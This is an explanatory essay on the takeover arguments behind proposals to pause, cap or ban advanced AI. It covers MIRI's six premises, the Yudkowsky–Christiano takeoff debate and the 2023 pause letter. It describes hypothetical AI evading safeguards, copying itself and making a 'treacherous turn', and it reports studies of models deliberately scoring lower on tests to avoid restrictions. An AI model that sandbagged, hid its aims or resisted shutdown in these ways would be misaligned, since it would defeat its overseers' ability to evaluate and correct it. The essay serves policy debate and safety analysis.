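# Sudden-takeover beliefs behind proposals to pause, cap or ban advanced AI

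## Sudden takeover and the argument from it to a halt

A sudden takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain control over humanity faster than people can respond, and people cannot win it back. The worry is almost as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of it. For decades, though, hardly anyone who took it seriously asked for AI research to stop. Since 2023 many people have, with proposals ranging from a six-month pause in training to a worldwide ban with no end date.

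Experts disagree about whether a sudden takeover could happen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research that drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, found that some experts consider human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, is near one extreme. In *The Problem*, MIRI's public statement of its case, its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon.

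### Training runs, FLOP, the frontier and alignment

Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out the rules they follow. They start with a network of billions of numbers, called weights, set to random values. They feed in examples, and after each output an automatic procedure adjusts every weight slightly, depending on whether that weight made the correct answer more or less likely. After billions of repetitions the network gives useful answers, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains. The whole process for one model is called a training run. For the largest models, the main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

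A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of FLOP it uses. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model to take more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. By 2025 about 30 models had passed that mark, according to an estimate in MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty. The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the training runs that produce them. Those systems change, so a law about "frontier AI" covers different ones each year unless its drafters set a numerical threshold.

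*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that the party intends, and misaligned if it pursues others. Alignment is enough for control but not strictly necessary, since strong enough safeguards might contain a misaligned system. Superintelligence is, roughly, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though legislators have defined it in several conflicting ways.

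### What a takeover would look like, and what it is not

MIRI compares a superintelligence to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of research every week. In MIRI's scenario, the system would seem harmless or make itself indispensable until it could act decisively. It could prepare several approaches at once and would need only one to work. It would not need to be malicious. The chess program Stockfish captures pieces because captures help it win, and MIRI expects a superintelligence with the wrong goal to take people's resources, and their ability to switch it off, because doing so would help it achieve that goal.

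Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, tell a story of sudden takeover in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their fictional AI, Sable, evades its safeguards, copies itself and improves until nobody can oppose it. In a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) found the people in the story implausibly passive. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and investigators who notice its attacks always blame human hackers.

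Official definitions of loss of control are wider than sudden takeover. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Neither definition mentions speed, so both also cover a loss of control over decades, in which people hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, or because they trust the results, until nobody can follow the decisions well enough to overrule them. Researchers call this passive loss of control. Its best-known form is gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence with no single moment of takeover, which supports a case for halting that doesn't depend on a sudden event.

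Misuse differs from takeover because a person chooses the harm and the AI does what that person wants. Alignment doesn't protect against misuse and may make it worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that misaligned general AI poses catastrophic risks, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. In an accident, nobody intends harm and nothing resists the repair. For that reason, Google DeepMind's researchers expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, to handle most AI mistakes (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). A takeover is harder to guard against because the system would work against the people trying to stop it.

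### The six premises

The argument from this picture to a global halt combines six claims. *The Problem* contains all six, though MIRI does not number them this way, and other advocates rely on some more than others.

*Reach* is the claim that methods close to today's can produce AI able to overpower humanity. MIRI argues for it partly from hardware, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire and a developer can often enlarge a system just by connecting more chips. It also cites AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that went from no knowledge of the game to beating every human player in three days. MIRI infers that an AI so far ahead in science would soon be as far ahead in weapons and technology. Kraus doubts this because intelligence is not the same as power. Kraus argues that tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories would close off many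 routes to takeover, and that by the time a superintelligence appeared, there might be billions of other capable AI agents in its way.

The *misalignment* premise is that the system would not want what people want. Without it, the system's reach would matter little. Training rewards outputs, and many different inner goals can produce the same good outputs while a system is weak and under observation. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. MIRI draws an analogy to evolution, which selected people for reproduction and gave them a taste for sugar that now harms their health. MIRI adds that almost any goal is easier to achieve if a system has more resources and isn't switched off, so a wide range of wrong goals would push it toward seizing control.

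Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could stop, run tests and change course. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a post written against the book, likewise calls the core argument much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares claim. Experiments have not settled the matter. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight relevant traits, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This label describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. The studies covered models released up to mid-2025, mostly in artificial settings, and none was sound enough to support a stronger verdict that any of the traits was present.

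*Speed* is the claim that AI would pass from manageable to overpowering faster than institutions could react. Its usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In the MIRI report *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think such a loop might yield substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A legislature would not have time to act in two months but could do quite a lot in three years, particularly if AI of roughly human ability is in wide use by then and everyone can see what it does. Kraus expects visible trouble along the way, such as job losses and AI-assisted crime, which could alarm the public into acting.

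The next premise, *no recovery*, is that people get no second attempt. Engineers normally learn from failure, but they could not learn from one that ended human control. Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relays the book's comparison with landing a spacecraft on Mars, where testing on Earth only approximates the conditions that count. Developers can align an AI only while it is too weak to take over, and must hope that the alignment holds once it is strong enough. Kraus sees no proof of such a sharp break between the two stages. If ability grows in small steps, each generation gives evidence about the next, and developers get many attempts before the one that matters. An AI might also try too early and fail, which would serve as a warning. The LessWrong forum post *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* accepts that an AI with a 10% chance of success might gamble,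 but maintains that an AI with a 95% chance is still in a situation nobody has tested. Most of the disagreement about alignment is over how much earlier tests would show about that situation.

The *unknown threshold* premise is that nobody can say beforehand which system will cross the line. If developers knew, they could stop just short of it. Scher and colleagues hold that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. Testing a finished model helps less than one would hope. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would restrict their release, and they note that capabilities may combine in ways that researchers do not yet understand. Responsible researchers may also never be able to test the most dangerous traits under realistic conditions, according to Uuk and colleagues, so proof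 of the danger may come only with the takeover itself.

The last premise, *any developer*, is that one builder anywhere is enough for a takeover. An ordinary weapon gives its owner an advantage, but MIRI denies that a superintelligence would have an owner in this sense. On its view, it makes no difference whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship builds it. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, used the same premise in a 2026 essay in Persuasion, arguing that even if one scientist found a solution, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without it. The premise depends on misalignment. If a careful builder could align its system, it would matter enormously who built one first, and the case for a halt would have to be weighed against a case for racing.

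### Which premise supports which part of a halt

The reach premise identifies what to halt, because it gives a reason to stop today's line of work instead of waiting for some future invention. The other five premises affect the form the halt takes.

| Feature of the halt | Premises that support it | What could replace the feature if they were false |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Unknown threshold, speed | Developers train up to a known safe limit |
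| Stopping before proof of harm | No recovery, speed | Governments respond to the first serious failure |
| Stopping everywhere | Any developer | One country, or a few, pass their own laws |
| Stopping without an end date | Misalignment, no recovery | A fixed term, long enough for a repair that engineers already understand |

Scher and colleagues also argue for stopping early because once a dangerous model exists, somebody can run it, and governments then have to police every use as well as every training run. They also estimate how soon rivals would catch up if a pause did not cover every country. The nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, and a pact between the two countries with no enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. Both estimates measure the time a rival needs to reach today's frontier, which may be well below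 the level that is dangerous.

### Why repeated attempts matter

A small risk becomes a large one if people take it often enough and cannot undo a loss. Suppose that each new frontier system carries a 2% chance of an irrecoverable loss, and that developers build 20 of them. The chance of getting through one is 0.98, and the chance of getting through all 20 is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.67. The chance of losing somewhere along the way is therefore

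1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33,

or about 33%. By the 35th system it passes one half. Nobody has measured the 2%, which is only there to show the arithmetic. The 20 is modest beside the roughly 30 models that had already passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, so that surviving one system is no evidence about the next, and that the risk per system stays constant. Both assumptions can be disputed. If developers learned enough from each system to halve the risk of the next, the total over 20 systems would be only about 4%. If the 2% instead reflected one uncertainty common to all the systems, such as whether their shared training method is safe at all, a safe first system would mean the rest were safe too, and the total would stay at 2%. If the risk rose as systems grew stronger, as MIRI expects, the total would be higher than 33%. Kraus thinks experience might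 bring the risk down, while MIRI thinks developers can learn little about strong systems from weak ones.

Without the no-recovery premise, the same 2% risk per system would be much less serious. Twenty systems would still produce 0.4 failures on average, but people would repair the damage and learn from the failures how to make later systems safer. A pause that ends with the risk per system unchanged only postpones the same 20 risks, so advocates who accept all six premises usually ask for a halt that lasts until a condition is met, not until a fixed date.

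### Pause, cap, prohibition and treaty

The proposals use four easily confused devices, including pauses and prohibitions. A pause, or moratorium, temporarily stops training or development, either for a set time or until a condition is met. A prohibition has no end date, and governments would lift it only if stated conditions came true, or never. The two overlap when a pause has a demanding condition, so a "pause until we know how to do this safely" may turn out to be a prohibition in practice.

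A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used to train or run an AI system. Development can continue below the limit, and algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less computation, weakens the cap over time. Scher and colleagues put the historical saving at about threefold a year. At that rate, after three years, a developer who obeyed a cap of 10^24 FLOP could build a system that now takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better methods too.

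A treaty between states can include a pause, a cap or a ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, would establish a global moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues combine a cap, a research ban and a halt in one text. The halt could last decades and would end only after the field had spent several years building a record of solving alignment problems.

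### The premise test

People who support the same proposal may believe different things about AI, so a proposal's wording is a better guide to the premises it depends on than speeches supporting it. To apply the premise test, a reader takes the operative clause (the sentence that forbids or requires something), drops one premise from the argument for it, and checks whether the clause still follows.

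A hypothetical proposal might read: "No one, in any country, may train an AI system with more than 10^25 FLOP until an international panel finds that developers can control such systems." The words "in any country" rest on the premise that any developer could cause a takeover. If only the leading companies could, laws in the few countries that have such companies would be enough, though the case for the cap and the panel would remain. The 10^25 figure rests on the premise that no one knows where the danger begins. If engineers could show that it began near 10^27 FLOP, a cap a hundred times lower would forbid a great deal of harmless work.

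If a takeover would not be fast, governments could let the runs go ahead under inspection and step in at the first bad sign. If recovery were possible, they could step in even later, after a real failure, as they have with many technologies. In either case, the demand for a finding in advance becomes ordinary caution, which its supporters have to weigh against its drawbacks. If the systems were not misaligned, the panel's condition would be nearly pointless, since systems that shared human aims would give developers little to control. And if reach is false, meaning that no system built by methods like today's could overpower anyone, fear of takeover gives no reason for the clause.

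The test can show which premises an argument needs, but not whether they are true. If the takeover argument fails, another argument may still support the same proposal. A government afraid of AI-designed weapons, for example, might want the same cap with a panel that asked about misuse. Scher and colleagues base their case mainly on misalignment, but they expect allies of this kind and point out that a halt would also help against mass unemployment and geopolitical instability.

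## Why early believers in a sudden takeover did not ask for a halt, 1965 to 2022

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea of a rapid machine takeover to 1951, when Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and that people should expect them "to take control". I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of humanity, so people should give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

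Good published his best-known version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), six years after an earlier one. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

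Good wanted the machine built soon, and his opening sentence was "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." According to the documentary maker James Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good thought only better minds could solve problems such as war, pollution and the nuclear arms race. Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention anyone needed only if it were docile enough to explain how to control it, a condition that people who quote him often leave out. In an autobiographical note from 1998, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He still didn't ask anyone to stop, because he thought international competition made it impossible to keep the machines from taking over.

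### How fast an explosion would be

Good's argument shows that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how soon. If each round of improvement brought half the gain of the round before, the total gain would never reach twice the first. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in 2008. Hanson doubted that one system could race ahead of everyone else, and Yudkowsky thought it could.

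In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that both sides write down curves showing how much extra ability they expected a given amount of thought to produce. They could then check the curves against evidence such as the evolution of human brains, the growth of computing power and the improvement of chess programs.

The central quantity behaves like the multiplication factor in a nuclear reactor. Suppose that each improvement makes *k* further improvements possible. If *k* is below 1, the total is

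1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k),

so at *k* = 0.999 progress stops after about 1,000 improvements. At *k* = 1.001 it never stops. Yudkowsky used this comparison to argue that a tiny change in a system could have an enormous effect. But passing the threshold doesn't settle the speed. At 1.001, ability to improve takes about 693 rounds to double, which is half a day if a round lasts a minute and 58 years if it lasts a month.

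The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the theory its standard vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Brundage (2015), in a journal review, judged the book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier writing on the subject. Bostrom described the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of growth = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of the work on itself, optimisation power grows with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster still if it falls. Bostrom called a takeoff (the passage from roughly human ability to superintelligence)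 slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes, hours or days.

A fast takeoff would matter politically because the leading project could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for complete world domination. The AI itself might use that lead. In what Bostrom called the *treacherous turn*, a misaligned AI cooperates while it is weak to keep people from interfering, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win.

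### The first critical try

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons why he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities like a human's, to kill everyone. He argued that most of the danger comes from having to get alignment right on the *first critical try*, the first time a system is able to kill everyone if it is misaligned. The no-recovery premise is based on this argument.

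One difficulty is that whatever developers instil in a weak system has to carry over to a much more capable one, which has options it never had in training. Some problems may also appear late. A system has no reason to fake good behaviour until it understands that people are evaluating it. If that happens about midway through the sequence of problems, half of them will appear after evidence from the system's behaviour has become unreliable.

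Yudkowsky thought people would solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries, and that they might need six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He also set a low bar for success, which was a system that could carry out one decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. His argument therefore depends heavily on how much the critical system differs from the last one that people can safely study, which was the subject of his longest dispute with another alignment researcher.

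### Christiano against Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, set out the opposing view in a 2018 essay. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is almost as useful, so the world would already be in upheaval when the most dangerous systems arrived. He offered a testable prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it doubled over any one-year period. This view is misleadingly called "slow takeoff", since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now.

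His main evidence was that most technologies improve this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He thought the human brain was the best counterexample, since humans are biologically similar to chimpanzees but have had vastly more effect on the world. But he expected no comparable jump in AI, because evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or building an economy, whereas developers would try to make each AI system as useful as possible.

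Yudkowsky answered him in a long online exchange in 2021. He expected the economy to grow at something like 5% a year until the day everyone died, because regulation and institutional inertia would keep weaker AI from transforming the economy but would not stop a dangerous system. He also argued that small differences in ability can produce large differences in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of a plan would do nothing, because people would catch it, while one that could hide all of it might act. He thought the difference between chimpanzees and humans proved that a modest change in design can produce many new abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

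Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet that would settle anything before it was too late. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded one on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. He put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. Christiano had said beforehand that losing might raise his estimate of the chance of a fast ("hard") takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also warned that the bet was a poor test of the main question, because he expected smooth progress mainly in crowded fields and few people had invested in automated theorem proving. World output has not doubled in any four-year period, so by Christiano's definition the takeoff has not begun and his main prediction remains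 untested.

If Christiano is right, the speed premise is weaker, because governments would see AI disrupting the economy before any system could overpower them. The no-recovery premise is weaker too, because developers could learn from survivable failures as AI advanced in small steps.

But a continuous path can still be too fast for a legislature. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubling its speed again within perhaps six months, and again within three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 12 months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …). In practice something would break the pattern, such as a shortage of chips, but the path would be smooth and most of the change would still happen within a year. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous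 but a bad place to ski. In the model he describes there, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

Recovery might also fail on a smooth path. People could ignore the warnings or come to depend on systems they could no longer switch off, and human control could decline abruptly even if output rose smoothly. Christiano himself allowed a 30% chance that he was wrong. His view makes an unrecoverable sudden takeover much less likely, but someone who held it could still think the remaining risk justified a halt.

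### Why they did not ask for a halt

The participants in these debates were often certain of the danger, but they usually advised working on alignment and worrying about who would build the first powerful AI. One exception was Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who proposed in *Wired* in 2000 that humanity give up some lines of research in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology. Few of the people working on the risk of AI takeover adopted his proposal, and the rest gave several reasons for not doing so.

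Many thought a halt was infeasible. Bostrom compared humanity to children playing with a bomb, each with a separate trigger, and saw almost no chance that all of them would put it down. The historian Michael Bess had a milder doubt. In *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020), he welcomed the idea of an indefinite postponement until the machines were provably safe, but thought they would give their makers so much power that the logic of an arms race would be hard to resist. Judging a postponement's chances from the historical record, he wrote that "we shouldn't bank on it".

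Yudkowsky's 2022 list contains the most detailed objection. He estimated that five other developers would be able to destroy the world about two years after the leading one could, because the chips that run AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. An agreement among the powerful developers to hold back would only delay that point, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely all over the world. The same any-developer premise now supports demands for a *global* halt, but in 2022 Yudkowsky took it as a reason to expect that no halt could work.

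A partial halt might also be worse than none, because the careful builders would be the ones to stop. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, replied to Joy in 2005 that broad bans would push research underground and leave it to the least responsible people. Yudkowsky complained in 2022 that people who openly disdained talk of AGI safety ran some of the largest AI laboratories, such as Facebook's. Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage strengthens this concern. If the first project to succeed can dominate the world, it matters a great deal that this project is careful, and a careful project that stops gives up its lead. Bostrom recommended *differential technological development*, which means slowing harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones. That allows some delay to AI, but in practice it emphasized getting alignment work done first.

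Early writers also hoped that alignment would be solved in time. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Its research programme was to design a "Friendly AI" with goals that would be good for people. The nine questions about Friendly AI in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* cover topics such as confining a superintelligence and teaching it a moral code, but none is about not building one.

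That plan did involve stopping other developers. Yudkowsky held that whoever aligned the first powerful system would have to use it for a *pivotal act*, something drastic enough to prevent everyone else from building a misaligned one. His usual example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used for AI, though he chose it to show the scale of the task and said he would not recommend it. His plan thus depended on a worldwide halt, enforced by an AI because he did not expect governments to enforce one. By 2022 he had lost hope in the technical solution too, because he thought no one was on course to align such a system, and he still saw no political solution.

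### Grace's case for slowing down

In her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, criticized people who feared extinction from AI for mostly dismissing the idea of slowing it down. She pointed out that not building a dangerous machine is an obvious response to the danger. She also made fun of them for spending years trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness and then calling it unrealistic to persuade other people to hold back.

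Grace also responded to the argument that coordination is hopeless because a halt needs everyone's agreement. She replied that slowing down comes in degrees. Researchers can decline to work on the most dangerous projects, funders can withdraw, and governments can add requirements, and each of these can gain time without a worldwide treaty. She added that societies have often held back technologies with real economic or scientific value, such as human cloning and nuclear power. These precedents are only partly encouraging, because cloning people brings no country a military advantage and many countries have gone on building nuclear power stations.

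Another argument was that AI is an arms race, so a country or company that slows down loses. Grace questioned whether the comparison fits. In an ordinary arms race, the winner is better off than the loser. If the first superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else, winning is no better than losing, and a competitor's best move is to stop and convince its rivals of the danger. This works only if the rivals believe that a superintelligence would be misaligned. A rival that expects to control its system sees an ordinary race, and will treat the warning as a trick or as an opportunity to get ahead.

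Grace asked people to take slowing down seriously as a strategy, but she did not propose a particular ban. Her essay fell between the old view that stopping was impossible and the campaigns that began a few months later.

### The two judgments that turn the belief into a demand

Someone who accepts all six premises still needs to make two further judgments before asking for a halt: that alignment will probably not be ready in time, and that stopping is politically possible. A simple calculation explains how they interact. Let *a* be the chance that humanity survives without a campaign for a halt, *b* the chance if the campaign succeeds, and *c* the chance if it fails and only the careful builders stop. If *s* is the probability of success, campaigning improves the odds when

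s × b + (1 − s) × c > a, or s > (a − c) / (b − c).

Suppose that a successful halt would raise the chance of survival to 90%. An optimist about alignment might put that chance at 50% with no campaign and 30% after a failed one, so a campaign is worth trying only if its chance of success is above one in three. A pessimist might put the figures at 10% and 5%, in which case a 6% chance of success is enough. These numbers are invented, but the general pattern doesn't depend on them. The less people expect from alignment research, the lower the chance of success they need to justify a campaign. If a campaign has no chance of success, though, it isn't worth trying even for a pessimist, because it can only do harm.

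People who expect a very fast intelligence explosion may still ask for something other than a halt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and it argues for preparing. In 2022, Yudkowsky despaired of alignment and his *s* was near zero. Within a year he was publicly asking governments to shut down large AI training runs everywhere. His estimate of the danger could hardly have risen much in that time, since he had already thought extinction close to certain.

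## The six-month pause letter of March 2023

Three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded in 2014, published the first call to slow AI that attracted mass support. The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is a two-page open letter dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, though his MIRI colleague Nate Soares signed.

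### The request

The institute asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

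Under the pause, most AI work could continue, including improving and selling existing systems. The institute stressed that only a handful of developers could train anything larger than GPT-4, so few people would have to stop. It also cited OpenAI, which had recently written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The institute agreed and added, "That point is now."

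It is less clear when the pause would have ended. The institute's answers to common questions, published on 31 March, described a pause of six months. Its recommendations to governments, published two weeks later, described one lasting until the labs had protocols that made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter supports both readings because it proposes a pause of "at least" six months and also includes that standard for the protocols. People could therefore sign it as a short break if they thought the labs could write good protocols by the autumn, or as an indefinite halt if they thought such protocols were decades away.

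### The four questions

The letter's case for a pause rests largely on four rhetorical questions. Two of them are whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda and falsehood, and whether they should automate all jobs, even the fulfilling ones. Neither involves a takeover, since people or employers choose how to use AI in both cases. The damage could be severe without any system escaping control.

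The other two questions come closer to describing a sudden takeover. The institute asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". A sudden takeover would bring about either outcome, but neither question specifies that the change would be sudden. The word "eventually" suggests a long process, and minds that outnumber people and then make them obsolete fit gradual disempowerment at least as well as they fit a coup. The body of the letter does not mention extinction, an intelligence explosion or a system that hides its aims, though its footnotes list Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alongside research on the labour market and on the social harms of language models.

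Tegmark himself believed much more than this. In an interview six months later (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*), he made most of the argument for a global halt, almost none of which is in the letter. He expected very fast improvement once machines could do AI research better than people, which is the speed premise. He compared the companies to drivers racing towards a cliff in fog so thick that nobody knows where the edge is, which is the unknown-threshold premise. He also said that if anyone built an out-of-control superintelligence, Americans and Chinese would die alike.

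Bengio gave yet another reason for signing. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, quoted him as saying that machines had passed a critical threshold because they could now converse with people and pretend to be human.

### What the six months were for

The institute's main complaint was that the labs were in an "out-of-control race" and that governments and safety researchers could not keep up. It explained what to do with the time in the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which it published on 12 April. The paper begins with harms that already existed, such as misinformation and discrimination, and goes on to unstable labour markets, concentrated corporate power and cheap weapons. AI systems that pursue goals with no regard for human life come last. The paper contains seven recommendations:

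1. Governments should require independent auditors to certify powerful general-purpose systems before release.
2. Developers should have to complete a risk assessment before they get access to large amounts of computing power.
3. Each country should set up a capable AI agency.
4. Developers should be strictly liable for harm, meaning that they would pay for it even if nobody could prove negligence.
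5. Governments should require watermarks in AI models, so that developers can trace leaks.
6. Governments should spend much more on technical safety research.
7. New standards should help people recognise AI-generated content and biased recommendations.

The second and sixth recommendations are the most relevant to a takeover. The second would require cloud companies and chip suppliers to check their customers, and chips to carry software that could alert regulators to an unauthorised training run. A government could use the same controls to enforce a much longer halt. In support of the sixth, the institute estimated that only about 100 people worldwide worked full time on making AI safe and aligned, a figure it acknowledged was probably too low, while private investment in AI was nearly $100 billion in 2022.

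The institute conceded that governments might not finish all this in six months, but said a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they made a start. That aim is modest and reasonable, since law lags behind the industry and a certification scheme is easier to draft if the systems it covers do not change every few months. But a start on legislation does not by itself make the next model safer, and the institute did not explain how to judge whether six months had been enough.

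### Applying the premise test

Someone could reject any one of the six premises and still support the letter's request. People who expected a slow loss of control, or who thought mistakes would be repairable, could still want the labs to stop and agree on rules. People who rejected the misalignment premise could want the protocols to deal with misuse instead. Even those who thought that methods like today's would never produce an AI able to overpower humanity might want time to prepare for propaganda and job losses, although a pause would do little about the harms that GPT-4 itself could cause, because GPT-4 would still be sold.

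A pause this short also does not need the any-developer premise. One common objection was that other countries would catch up. The institute replied that six months was too little time for that, and that nobody wins by building a system that may be uncontrollable. The first argument depends on the pause being short. Scher and colleagues later thought the nearest Chinese company might need about six months to catch up, so a longer pause would have needed many more participants.

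A six-month pause fits the claim that the labs were racing without safety rules. Each lab might prefer to go slower but fear that the others would not, and the remedy for that is an agreement. A few companies might reach one in six months. They already know how to run audits and delay a release, so they could spend the time negotiating these precautions.

It doesn't suit an unsolved alignment problem. Nobody in 2023 had shown that six months of extra work on it would make a decisive difference. Take the earlier example of 20 systems with a total risk of about 33%. If researchers used the pause to find a method that cut the risk per system from 2% to 1%, the total would fall to

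1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18,

or about 18%. If the labs used it only to agree on reporting forms, the total would stay where it was, or even rise if the pause allowed an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or methods that lets developers jump ahead when they resume.

If nobody knows which system will be the first dangerous one, the only reason to put the line just above GPT-4 is that no one had yet built anything beyond it. That is a sensible place to stop if the aim is to stay on tested ground, but it gives no reason to start again after six months, since the next system would be as untested in September as it had been in March. The letter fits all six premises only if it is read as asking labs to wait indefinitely, until their protocols meet the standard. Read that way, the proposal is close to a prohibition.

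### No measure for "more powerful than GPT-4"

The institute anticipated the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It answered that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so the pause could apply to runs above some threshold, which it didn't specify.

A threshold in FLOP would have let labs judge in advance whether a planned training run was allowed, because they can estimate a run's computation before it begins. They could not always have done so under a rule about "power", because developers can only test how capable a system is once they have trained it. But OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training computation, so the institute had to rely on an outside estimate from the research group Epoch. Epoch put it at about eight times that of the next largest model, Google's Minerva, and about 70 times that of GPT-3. Without the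 true figure, the other labs could not have known exactly where the line was, and an inspector could not have checked whether they had crossed it.

Under a computation limit, a lab that stayed at GPT-4's level could still have built a noticeably better system, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Scher and colleagues later estimated that this reduction is threefold each year, which is a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of three) in six months.

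GPT-4's lead over other models also made the request look one-sided. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a reply to the letter, objected that the limit applied mainly to OpenAI and gave its competitors time to catch up, including companies that employed some of the signatories. The suspicion of self-interest had some basis, since the signatories included Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI, and Elon Musk, who announced a new AI company of his own that July. But many other signatories were academics with no such interest, and a competitor's motive for supporting a rule is not evidence about whether the rule is wise.

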